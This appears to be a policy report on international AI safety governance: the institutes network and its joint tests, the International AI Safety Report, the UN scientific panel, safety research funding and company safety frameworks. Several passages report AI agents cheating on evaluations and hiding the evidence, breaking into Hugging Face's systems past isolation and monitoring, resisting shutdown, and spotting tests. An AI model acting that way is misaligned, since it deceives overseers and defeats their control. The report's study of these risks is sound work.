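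In 2025 Singapore's institute led a larger exercise in which participants tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The safeguards tended to work somewhat less well outside English, but the gap varied by language and subject. The participants also used another AI model to grade the answers and found that humans still needed to check its grades.

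The ministers in Seoul had asked for this diversity, and it had a practical purpose. A developer that tests its model only in English may believe that the model refuses to explain how to commit fraud, even though it gives the explanation to a user in Nairobi who asks in Kiswahili.

A further exercise in 2025 covered AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the part on cybersecurity. Because methods for testing agents were new, the participants paid more attention to how to run the tests than to how the models scored. None of the three exercises was a pass-or-fail safety inspection.

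The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and dropped "safety" from the Network's name too, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported the official reason, a "re-focus" on long-term priorities. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* justifies the work by the need for public trust, which should help people adopt AI and create jobs. It does not mention risk, whereas the 2024 mission statement referred to "potential global risks" and to minimising harm.

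The next result came in Seoul in July 2026, when the members met alongside a large machine-learning conference and completed their first guidance on good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not develop. The guidance covers four stages of an evaluation:

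1. Evaluators define what they want to find out and choose benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) that fit.
2. They make results comparable by controlling the settings under which the model answers and the criteria for scoring.
3. They work on "capability elicitation", trying different prompts and tools until the model performs about as well as it can.
4. They keep proper logs, track the results and look for faults in the test itself.

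Elicitation is probably the most important for safety. Suppose an evaluator asks a model once to find a weakness in a piece of software, and it fails. An attacker may try a hundred times and give the model better tools, so the single failure is weak evidence about the danger. Two institutes that put different amounts of effort into elicitation could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, even if both reported their results honestly.

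The guidance builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. American technical work has therefore continued to shape the Network's methods, even though the centre had stopped publishing its findings on particular models the month before.

Three members published their own papers at the same time. Singapore's institute explained how to test a complete AI system, including the tools and data around the model, in conditions that resemble real use. France's INESIA advised evaluators with little time or money to ask first which decision their results could change, and to begin with light tests. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible about methods, except for material that could help someone build a weapon, attack a computer system or get around safeguards. The members plan to write more guidance, especially on agents.

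### Who is outside

The Network's members are nearly the same as the parties whose leaders endorsed the Seoul annex. Germany and Italy endorsed it but have no seats of their own, though the EU represents them indirectly. Kenya, the only African member, is also the only member that did not take part in the leaders' statement. The Network has no members from Latin America.

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries planned to cooperate "through our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", but 18 of those countries are not members of the international network of AI safety institutes. The 18 include India and the next two summit hosts, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Their governments accepted the aim of shared test methods, but the smaller group of network members now writes them.

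China, which has some of the world's leading AI developers, is the most important country missing from the network. According to the consultancy Access Partnership, China took part in the discussions in Seoul but did not endorse the ministers' statement. It was also not among the countries whose leaders called for a network. Network members can test Chinese models that anyone can download, but they have no agreed way to examine a Chinese model before its release or to compare results with Chinese evaluators.

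The mandate of the American centre, one of the network's most important members, makes Chinese membership less likely. Since June 2025 the centre's tasks have included looking for threats in the systems of "adversaries", a term that in Washington usually includes China. China would also have reasons to stay away, since taking part could reveal what its models can do.

### How much of paragraph 2.4 have governments carried out?

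The annex lists seven steps that governments might take. All but two, "taking advantage of existing initiatives" and strengthening one another's capacities, are specific enough to judge.

The record on sharing information about models is the most complicated. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together, and their institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and testing. But in September 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that the administration wanted to ensure the models were secure before partners received them. Anthropic had already withheld the latest version of Mythos from the institute without giving a reason.

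The US government reversed its request within weeks. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* cited a report in the Telegraph on 11 October that the developers could again give Britain early access to their models. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed it the next day. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was very confident that Britain could test the latest generation of models.

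The leaders had mentioned "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents", but the Network has shown little progress on this. It has not announced a common incident register or a duty to warn other members. Some governments have acted alone. NIST lists new guidance from CAISSI on how developers can prepare for and respond to incidents during training and evaluation, and Reuters reported in October that the president's new AI task force wanted developers to report security incidents. The OECD collects incidents from news coverage, so it misses breaches that nobody has disclosed.

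The gap is large enough that around 400 scientists from 34 countries called for a new international body in October 2026. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) says the body would set standards for containing advanced models and keep a register of significant security incidents, which should eventually be public. The signatories included AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They probably would not have asked for a register if the institutes already ran an adequate one.

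| Step in paragraph 2.4 | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about models | Partly done | The British and American institutes have an agreement, according to Transformer, but the American centre no longer publishes its assessments, and Business Standard reported the request to withhold models from Britain |
| Monitoring harms and incidents | No public evidence of joint monitoring | NIST lists national guidance; the scientists' appeal in Report.az asks for an international register |
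| Exchanging or jointly creating evaluations and data sets | Done | Members ran three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025 and published reports on them |
| Shared technical resources | Partly done | UK AISI describes common guidance and a new British playbook for evaluators, but no jointly run facility |
| Research security | Partly done | UK AISI summarises Canadian advice on which test material to keep secret; it is one member's paper and not a common standard |

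The institutes have done better at work that requires only a method and staff time than at work for which a government would have to share sensitive information, such as findings about an unreleased model or news of an embarrassing failure. The joint tests fit this pattern, since the first two used downloadable models, which the institutes could test without a developer's permission.

### Did the new names and the lack of powers empty the promise?

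Critics can point out that Britain, the United States and finally the Network dropped the word "safety", and that the American centre lost much of its independence. No institute outside the EU can stop a release. Transformer notes that no federal agency or frontier company in the United States is legally obliged to listen to the centre. When the administration restricted exports of Mythos and Fable in 2026, the centre seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and its findings apparently had little influence on the decision.

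Civil society groups worry about what will fill the gap. In September the administration asked companies to police themselves, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted outside evaluation firms. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, asked what role remains for government testers if companies hire their own. A hired evaluator may do excellent work, but the company decides what the evaluator sees and can end the contract. A public institute without legal powers has part of the same problem, as happened in Britain in September.

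The name changes are the weakest part of the criticism. The British and American bodies kept working on chemical and biological weapons, which were among the severe risks the ministers described in Seoul. The Canadian and Singaporean institutes kept "safety" in their names but have no more power as a result. The American list of "demonstrable risks" is more worrying because it omits the other danger the ministers named, a model that evades human oversight. The words "such as" in the list allow the centre to study that danger, but it has less reason to look for a risk that has not yet appeared if it is told to look for demonstrable ones.

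The lack of powers is not a broken promise, because governments offered only to share methods. The Network's supporters think that was a sensible place to begin. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who heads the Partnership on AI, calls the Network one of the most tangible results of the summit series. She compares the present situation to regulating road safety without speed limits, crash tests or an agreed definition of a car. She wants the institutes to work with the UN's scientific panel so that more countries have a say in what they measure.

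AI agents show why such work is needed. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. Older methods check whether the final booking is correct. An agent could pass that check after sending the traveller's passport details to the wrong website, and an evaluator would notice only by going through every step. Without a test that catches this, even a regulator with strong powers would approve the agent.

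The defence of measurement is therefore convincing only if the results reach somebody who can use them. The British institute's findings reach developers, and some appear in the documentation of new models. The American centre has carried out more than 40 assessments, but the public has learned nothing new from them since June. That is a more serious loss than a change of name, because the leaders in Seoul wanted a common body of evidence and most of the leading developers are based in the United States.

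Even a published result has limited use at present, because governments have not agreed on the thresholds the ministers had planned. If an institute reports that a model helped untrained people with a quarter of the steps needed to produce a toxin, each government or company has to decide for itself whether the model is too dangerous to release.

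## What was promised on safety research, and what came of it?

Governments can learn little about danger from a test result until research has established what the result means. Since 2023 they have promised a shared assessment of what scientists already know and an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" to find out more. They have also offered public support for safety research, without specifying an amount. The assessment now exists in two versions, the International AI Safety Report and the reports of a United Nations scientific panel. The network never became a single body, and the public money is modest and hard to add up.

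### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the summit agreed to this report separately from the Bletchley Declaration, which does not mention it, as a review of the "state of the science" led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain commissioned the work, and its AI Security Institute still shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

The interim edition, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, came out in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before Paris, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. Governments therefore had a new summary of the evidence for each summit.

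The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists an advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The countries include China, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. The United States had an adviser on the first edition but is not listed for the second.

A team of more than 30 people writes the text. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to the nominees, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the 2026 edition. The writers use the comments "where appropriate", so a government's nominee can object to a sentence but cannot remove it. Bengio has final responsibility for the text, which contains no policy recommendations.

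The three editions show how the evidence on severe risk has changed.

| Edition | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | No strong evidence that current systems made biological weapons easier to obtain | No significant risk from the systems known at the time, because their capabilities were limited |
| First, January 2025 | Newer models gave better technical help, and one company raised its own risk rating from "low" to "medium" | Current systems lacked the capabilities; experts disagreed widely about the next several years |
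| Second, February 2026 | Several companies could not rule out that new models would help novices, and added safeguards | Current systems still lacked the capabilities but were improving in relevant areas |

The biggest change is that several developers who tested new models in 2025 could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon. The ministers in Seoul had counted such help as a severe risk. A novice might still fail, because a weapon also requires materials and laboratory skill. Bengio and colleagues found it hard to assess how much those barriers still matter.

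Evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-associated groups already use general-purpose AI in their attacks. It was still uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

Testing has also become less reliable. Models distinguish tests from real use more often, and they find loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

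Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose rules that do not work or do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may act only after the damage is done. The report cannot resolve this dilemma, but it leaves less room for dispute about the facts.

The International AI Safety Report has had little visible effect on what governments then endorse. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition that highlighted model evaluations, "dangerous capability thresholds" and companies' commitments to act when a model reaches one. His government hosted the New Delhi summit later that month, and the declaration it drafted does not mention severe risk. Vaishnaw had evidently seen the evidence, so ignorance of the science does not explain the omission.

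### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, as governments had promised in the Global Digital Compact a year earlier. Its 40 members summarise existing research in an annual report for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance, and can publish shorter briefs on urgent subjects. The panel's work is supposed to be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. The founding resolution excludes military AI from the panel's scope.

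More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 seats, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The news aggregator Particle.news reports that the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly.

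Such appointments often pass without a vote, but the United States requested one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution that created both pass by consensus.

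Ukraine supported the Panel but not the Russian nominee, who it said helped manage a state-owned bank. China wanted the Panel to treat help for developing countries as a core issue. Britain asked the Panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The panel (2026) warned that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. But a high score may mean little if the model has memorised the answers, and many older tests are now too easy to distinguish a very capable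 model from an even better one.

The other main findings concern who controls the technology and whether anyone can control the systems themselves:

- Companies know far more about their models than governments do. They design most of the safety tests themselves, and government experts mainly receive the data that companies choose to share.
- There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory experiments, models have violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.
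- The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025.
- Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.
- More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from laws to codes of ethics, but their users rarely measure whether they work.

The last finding applies to most of the documents governments have endorsed since 2019. The Panel could not yet draw confident conclusions about the real-world effect of such documents. It also could not tell how far AI has raised the danger of a deliberately caused pandemic, although studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to work with engineered biological agents.

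The Panel's two co-chairs stressed different dangers when they presented the report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as warning that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, was more concerned that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". The Panel's wide mandate requires it to consider both concerns, and its report covers lost languages and chatbots for lonely people as well as weapons.

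### The Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident

On 21 September 2026 the Panel published its first brief, about AI agents that OpenAI had been evaluating that summer. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

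The brief distinguishes a system that makes mistakes from one that pursues the wrong goal. If a company asks an agent to pass a software test, an incompetent agent writes faulty code, a problem that a better model will probably fix. A misaligned agent looks for the answer key, and a better model will be better at finding it and hiding that it did so. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes passages in which the Panel placed the OpenAI agents in the second group because they worked together to cheat on an evaluation and conceal the evidence. Several layers of protection failed, including network isolation and monitoring.

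The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) identifies basic security failings as the immediate lesson. It describes a more serious concern that training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. Safeguards designed today may not work on an agent that understands and plans around them. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat that uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

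This sounds like a sharp change from February, when Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Part of the difference is that the Panel defines the term more broadly. In February it meant that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The Panel uses it for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People stopped the OpenAI agents, so the incident does not meet the February definition, though it casts doubt on how reliable their control was. The Panel also had newer evidence, since it was examining a break-in at a real company, while the February edition covered research published before December 2025.

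Some members worried about how the public would hear such warnings. Asked at the event about a former Anthropic employee's claim that AI could kill everyone within the decade, Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the Panel, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", The Straits Times reported in *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only extrapolate, which they still disagree about.

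Guterres endorsed the brief the same day and encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it. The brief thus received more political support than the February report did in New Delhi, but the Panel still depends on companies for evidence about incidents in their own laboratories.

### How independent are the two assessments?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a useful comparison. It lets governments help choose its questions, comment on its drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement damages the science's credibility, but that governments may ignore findings they had no part in. The IPCC's method is also slow, with six to seven years between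 major assessments.

Neither AI assessment gives governments that much control.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Agreement at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Governments' choice of people | They nominate advisers, but not the writers | They appoint the members from the Secretary-General's list |
| Governments' role in the text | Their nominees comment on a draft | No approval of findings |
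| Scope | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, except military AI |
| Secretariat | British AI Security Institute and Mila | Coordinated by the UN's digital office, with staff from ITU and UNESCO |
| United States | No nominee in 2026 | Voted against the appointments; two of the 40 members are American |

During the UN negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative influence over the Panel and more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to Oweke. The result is closer to what the richer countries wanted. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from governments or anyone else, and the UN cannot review or change their findings.

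A drawback of this independence is that governments can welcome either AI report and ignore the parts they dislike. A government that approves an IPCC summary line by line finds it awkward to dispute the science afterwards, but no government has approved any part of either AI report in that way.

Members' ties to companies are a more difficult problem. Four of the Panel's members work mainly for large American technology firms, which Oweke considers a risk to its independence. At the first meeting, Guterres answered such worries in general terms by pointing to conflict-of-interest safeguards (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Excluding everyone from industry would remove much of the knowledge about frontier models, so the best remedy is probably to disclose members' interests and keep them away from passages about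 their own employers. The founding resolution doesn't define such working methods, so Britain's request for published procedures is sensible.

Oweke writes that member states had been unwilling to give the Panel's secretariat to the UN's digital office alone, because UN agencies compete for money and mandates. That office now coordinates the secretariat and handles its fundraising, and other agencies contribute staff. The people who help with drafting and editing answer to the Panel on content. Still, the Panel called a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", and wrote that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres "may help" poorer countries. Both ideas may be good, but they go beyond summarising research and would give the UN more to do.

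McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that such a body can be non-political. He argues that choosing what counts as an opportunity or a risk involves political assumptions. He also sees a contradiction in warning about the power of a few companies while urging poorer countries to adopt AI quickly, since they would have to buy much of it from those companies.

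The Panel's preliminary report already addresses part of McNeil's criticism. The Panel acknowledged that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over it, and pointed to models with downloadable weights as one way to reduce this dependence. The Panel can also hardly be blamed for not recommending a redistribution of computing power, since its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. McNeil's criticism of the choice of subjects is stronger. It also applies to Bengio and colleagues, who narrowed their second edition to new risks at the frontier and dropped separate treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to avoid duplicating the Panel's work.

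Speed has also affected quality. The Panel's executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, without naming a country. Later, the report gives the figure as roughly 60%, for the United States only and compared with 1940. The mistake is minor, but outside reviewers might well have caught it, and the Panel planned its wider consultation with external experts for after publication. The Panel issued its starkest warning in a thematic brief, a format that, according to Oweke, receives even less scrutiny than the annual reports.

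Governments should also be careful about treating the two bodies' agreement on severe risk as independent confirmation. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other. Two more Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the February report, and the Panel cites that report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma. The agreement does show that a wider group of scientists found the evidence persuasive.

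The next test comes in May 2027, when the first full annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to inform the Dialogue's second meeting, in New York, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

### The research network and the Singapore Consensus

The network promised at Bletchley was supposed to support new work on frontier AI safety, whereas an assessment collects existing research. The governments gave the network no members, secretariat or budget. They said it "encompasses and complements" other cooperation, a description so broad that almost any joint project could count towards the promise.

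The group of AI safety institutes comes closest to such a network, but it has only ten members and works mostly on joint testing and evaluation methods. The New Delhi declaration mentions a network of "AI for Science" institutions, but that network is about using AI in scientific research, not making AI safe.

Scientists did more than governments to agree on what to study. In April 2025, Singapore's government hosted a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from American and Chinese universities, leading AI companies and several safety institutes. Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Dawn Song and the Chinese scholars Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin were among the organisers. The conference produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which appeared the following month.

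The scientists sorted research into three areas. Risk assessment covers how likely and how serious a harm is, and how to measure it. Development is about specifying what a system should do, building it to that specification and checking that it meets it. Control covers monitoring a system after deployment and intervening if it misbehaves.

A hospital that lets an AI agent order medicines would need all three kinds of research. Risk assessment researchers would measure how often the agent orders a dangerous quantity, and whether it does so more often when nobody seems to be watching. Development researchers would look for a way to train the agent to respect a limit even under pressure to save money, and to verify that it does. Control research would provide a monitor that detects unusual orders and a shutdown mechanism that the agent cannot disable. Using several layers of protection, so that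 if one fails another may still prevent the harm, is known as defence in depth.

The Hugging Face incident shows why the areas depend on each other. The evaluation was meant to assess risk, but the agents tried to cheat on it, and the controls around the test did not contain them. Better test questions would not have done much to prevent this.

Unlike a government declaration, the Singapore Consensus did not need official approval. Its authors spoke for themselves, so they could be specific about methods and open about unsolved problems. American and Chinese researchers could agree that an off switch should work without having to agree on export controls or human rights. The Consensus also identified research that rivals have a common interest in sharing, much as competing aircraft makers share safety information.

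But the document's contributors could not commit their governments to fund any of this research or their employers to share results. It lists priorities, but nobody is responsible for pursuing them or has to report which questions researchers have answered. A company that helped write it can keep its most relevant findings secret. Governments control budgets and can require access, but their summit texts do not say which research they want done.

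### How much public money followed?

None of the summit declarations sets a funding amount for safety research. Government spending on it therefore has to be pieced together from national announcements, which mix research with testing, staff costs and policy advice.

Much of the identifiable money goes to the AI safety institutes, which spend only part of it on research in the ordinary sense. At the Seoul summit, Britain added £8.5 million in grants for outside researchers studying how to protect society from AI's effects.

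Joint funding has been smaller still. When the institutes' network first met in November 2024, governments and charities announced a little over $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. South Korea pledged $7.2 million of that over four years, and the United States offered $3.8 million through its development agency, USAID. The Trump administration dismantled USAID the next year, so part of that money may never have reached researchers. The risks of AI-generated content were also modest compared with the weapons and loss of control that ministers had discussed in Seoul six months earlier.

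The Alignment Project, which the British institute launched in July 2025, is closer to what Bletchley seemed to promise. It funds research on making advanced AI systems act as their developers intend, with contributions from charities, companies and Canada's institute. Its funding grew from £15 million at launch to £27 million by February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft joined. It is probably the best example of international funding for research on severe risk, though it now relies partly on companies whose systems are being studied.

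The largest fund to come out of the summit series is Current AI, which France, charities and companies launched in Paris with an initial $400 million. It supports "public interest" AI, such as open data sets and tools. Some of that work may make AI safer, but safety research is not the fund's main aim.

The UN Panel has no large budget of its own either. It credits contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a charitable funder, with making its work possible, but does not give the amounts. Its members summarise research and do not fund experiments.

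No government or international organisation appears to have published a total for public spending on AI safety research. A reliable figure would be hard to produce because there is no agreed definition of safety research. A project that makes a medical system more accurate may count in one country and be classed as ordinary engineering in another. Companies also pay for a large share of the work on frontier models and do not publish comparable figures.

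Spending on AI itself is easier to count. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the capital spending of five large American technology companies was on course to rise from about $150 billion in 2023 to $770 billion in 2026. At the 2026 rate, the companies would spend the American centre's annual budget of $10 million in about seven minutes. The comparison is rough, since the companies are buying data centres and chips while the centre mostly pays specialists, and good safety research does not need to cost as much as the systems it studies. But it shows how little a government could spend and still claim to support the science.

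Publication counts give another rough indication. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, cited an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety. It called on large companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. That share is a judgement about priorities, and nobody has shown that it is the right amount. But it would give governments a target to report against, which no summit declaration contains.

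## Have companies done what the statements ask of developers?

Private companies build nearly all frontier models, so governments have left much of the work of preventing harm to them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about severe risks. Since February 2025, developers have also been able to report to the OECD on how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code. The leading American developers have published the policies they promised in Seoul, but researchers who scored those policies found them vague. Several companies have also weakened their promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous.

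### What companies promised in Seoul

Britain and South Korea obtained the commitments from companies on three continents. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, and Cohere from Canada. The others were Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

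In the copy of the Seoul Declaration from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the leaders recognise the "particular responsibility" of frontier developers but only "note" the companies' commitments, which is weak wording. They did not offer to check whether the companies kept the commitments.

Each company's main promise was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it measures severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a risk threshold. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, contains the full text. Under it, companies agreed to:

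1. Assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close a model is to them.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risks below the thresholds.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold, and continue only if they judge that the remaining risk is low enough.
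5. Assign people and resources to this work, and tell the public how they are carrying it out.

For example, one threshold in Meta's framework concerns a model that can break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. If a model reached this threshold in tests and no safeguard worked well enough, the last part of the fourth step would apply, in which companies promised, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

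This promise is stronger than any that governments made at the summits about their own conduct. But the company chooses the thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and it also runs the tests and judges the results.

The promises on outside testing are even weaker. Companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate" and explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess the risks, so a company could meet the second requirement by saying that no outsiders are involved. But the companies separately affirmed that they would follow current best practice, including external red-teaming.

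The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. This clause became important later because it makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise or revised it.

### Who published a safety framework?

More companies joined after the summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the government added organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The companies that joined later brought the total to 20. They include the chip maker NVIDIA, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax.

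By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies, including all the leading American developers, had published the frameworks they promised. Six had not, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The six were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

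The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has newer evidence on nine companies, up to 3 June 2026. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework almost 16 months after the deadline. Two other important Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never joined the commitments.

The table combines the institute's findings on three voluntary instruments with two of its grades, which run from A+ to F.

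| Company | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima report | EU code of practice | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Framework published | Yes | Signed | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Framework published | Yes | Signed | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Framework published | Yes | Signed | C | C |
| Meta | Framework published | No | Declined | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Framework published | No | Signed the safety and security chapter only | D | F |
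| Mistral | Joined, no framework | No | Signed | F | F |
| Z.ai | Joined, no framework | Not eligible | No public position | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not join | Not eligible | No public position | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | Did not join | Not eligible | No public position | F | F |

A company may publish a framework without following it. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they were still working on it. The institute could not verify these accounts.

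### What researchers found in the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve published frameworks for SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a company received between 0% (no mention) and 100% (an exemplary commitment), and definite commitments ("will") earned more than tentative ones ("may consider"). One researcher assessed each criterion first, and others reviewed the assessment.

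Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, which SaferAI had helped to write its framework, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

These figures look worse than they are because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of experience. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies already do. Stelling and colleagues combined the best scores any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all the provisions behind those scores would score 54%, three times the median.

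| Part of the framework | What it should contain | Median score | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known and new risks, and how each could lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who audits and what the public learns | 20% | 75% |

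The gap is largest in governance, which companies could improve without a scientific breakthrough. Banks and airlines already have risk officers and internal auditors, but seven of the twelve AI companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in any detail a role close to that of an executive risk officer.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining risk thresholds, the levels of risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. If a framework prohibits "severe" risk and the company decides after testing that the risk is "moderate", outsiders cannot show that it broke its promise. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are better suited to improving a company's own risk management than to holding it accountable.

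The study covers only what companies wrote, so a careful company may score worse than a careless one with a longer document. It also measures whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company could gain points for a clear threshold that is far too high. The scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 revision. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

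The institute's own index is broader. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and whistleblower protection. No company received a B overall. In the July 2026 edition, Meta had risen from a D to a D+ since the winter, while OpenAI had fallen from a C+ to a C and xAI from a D to an F. The reviewers recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisers. They also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that executives wanted.

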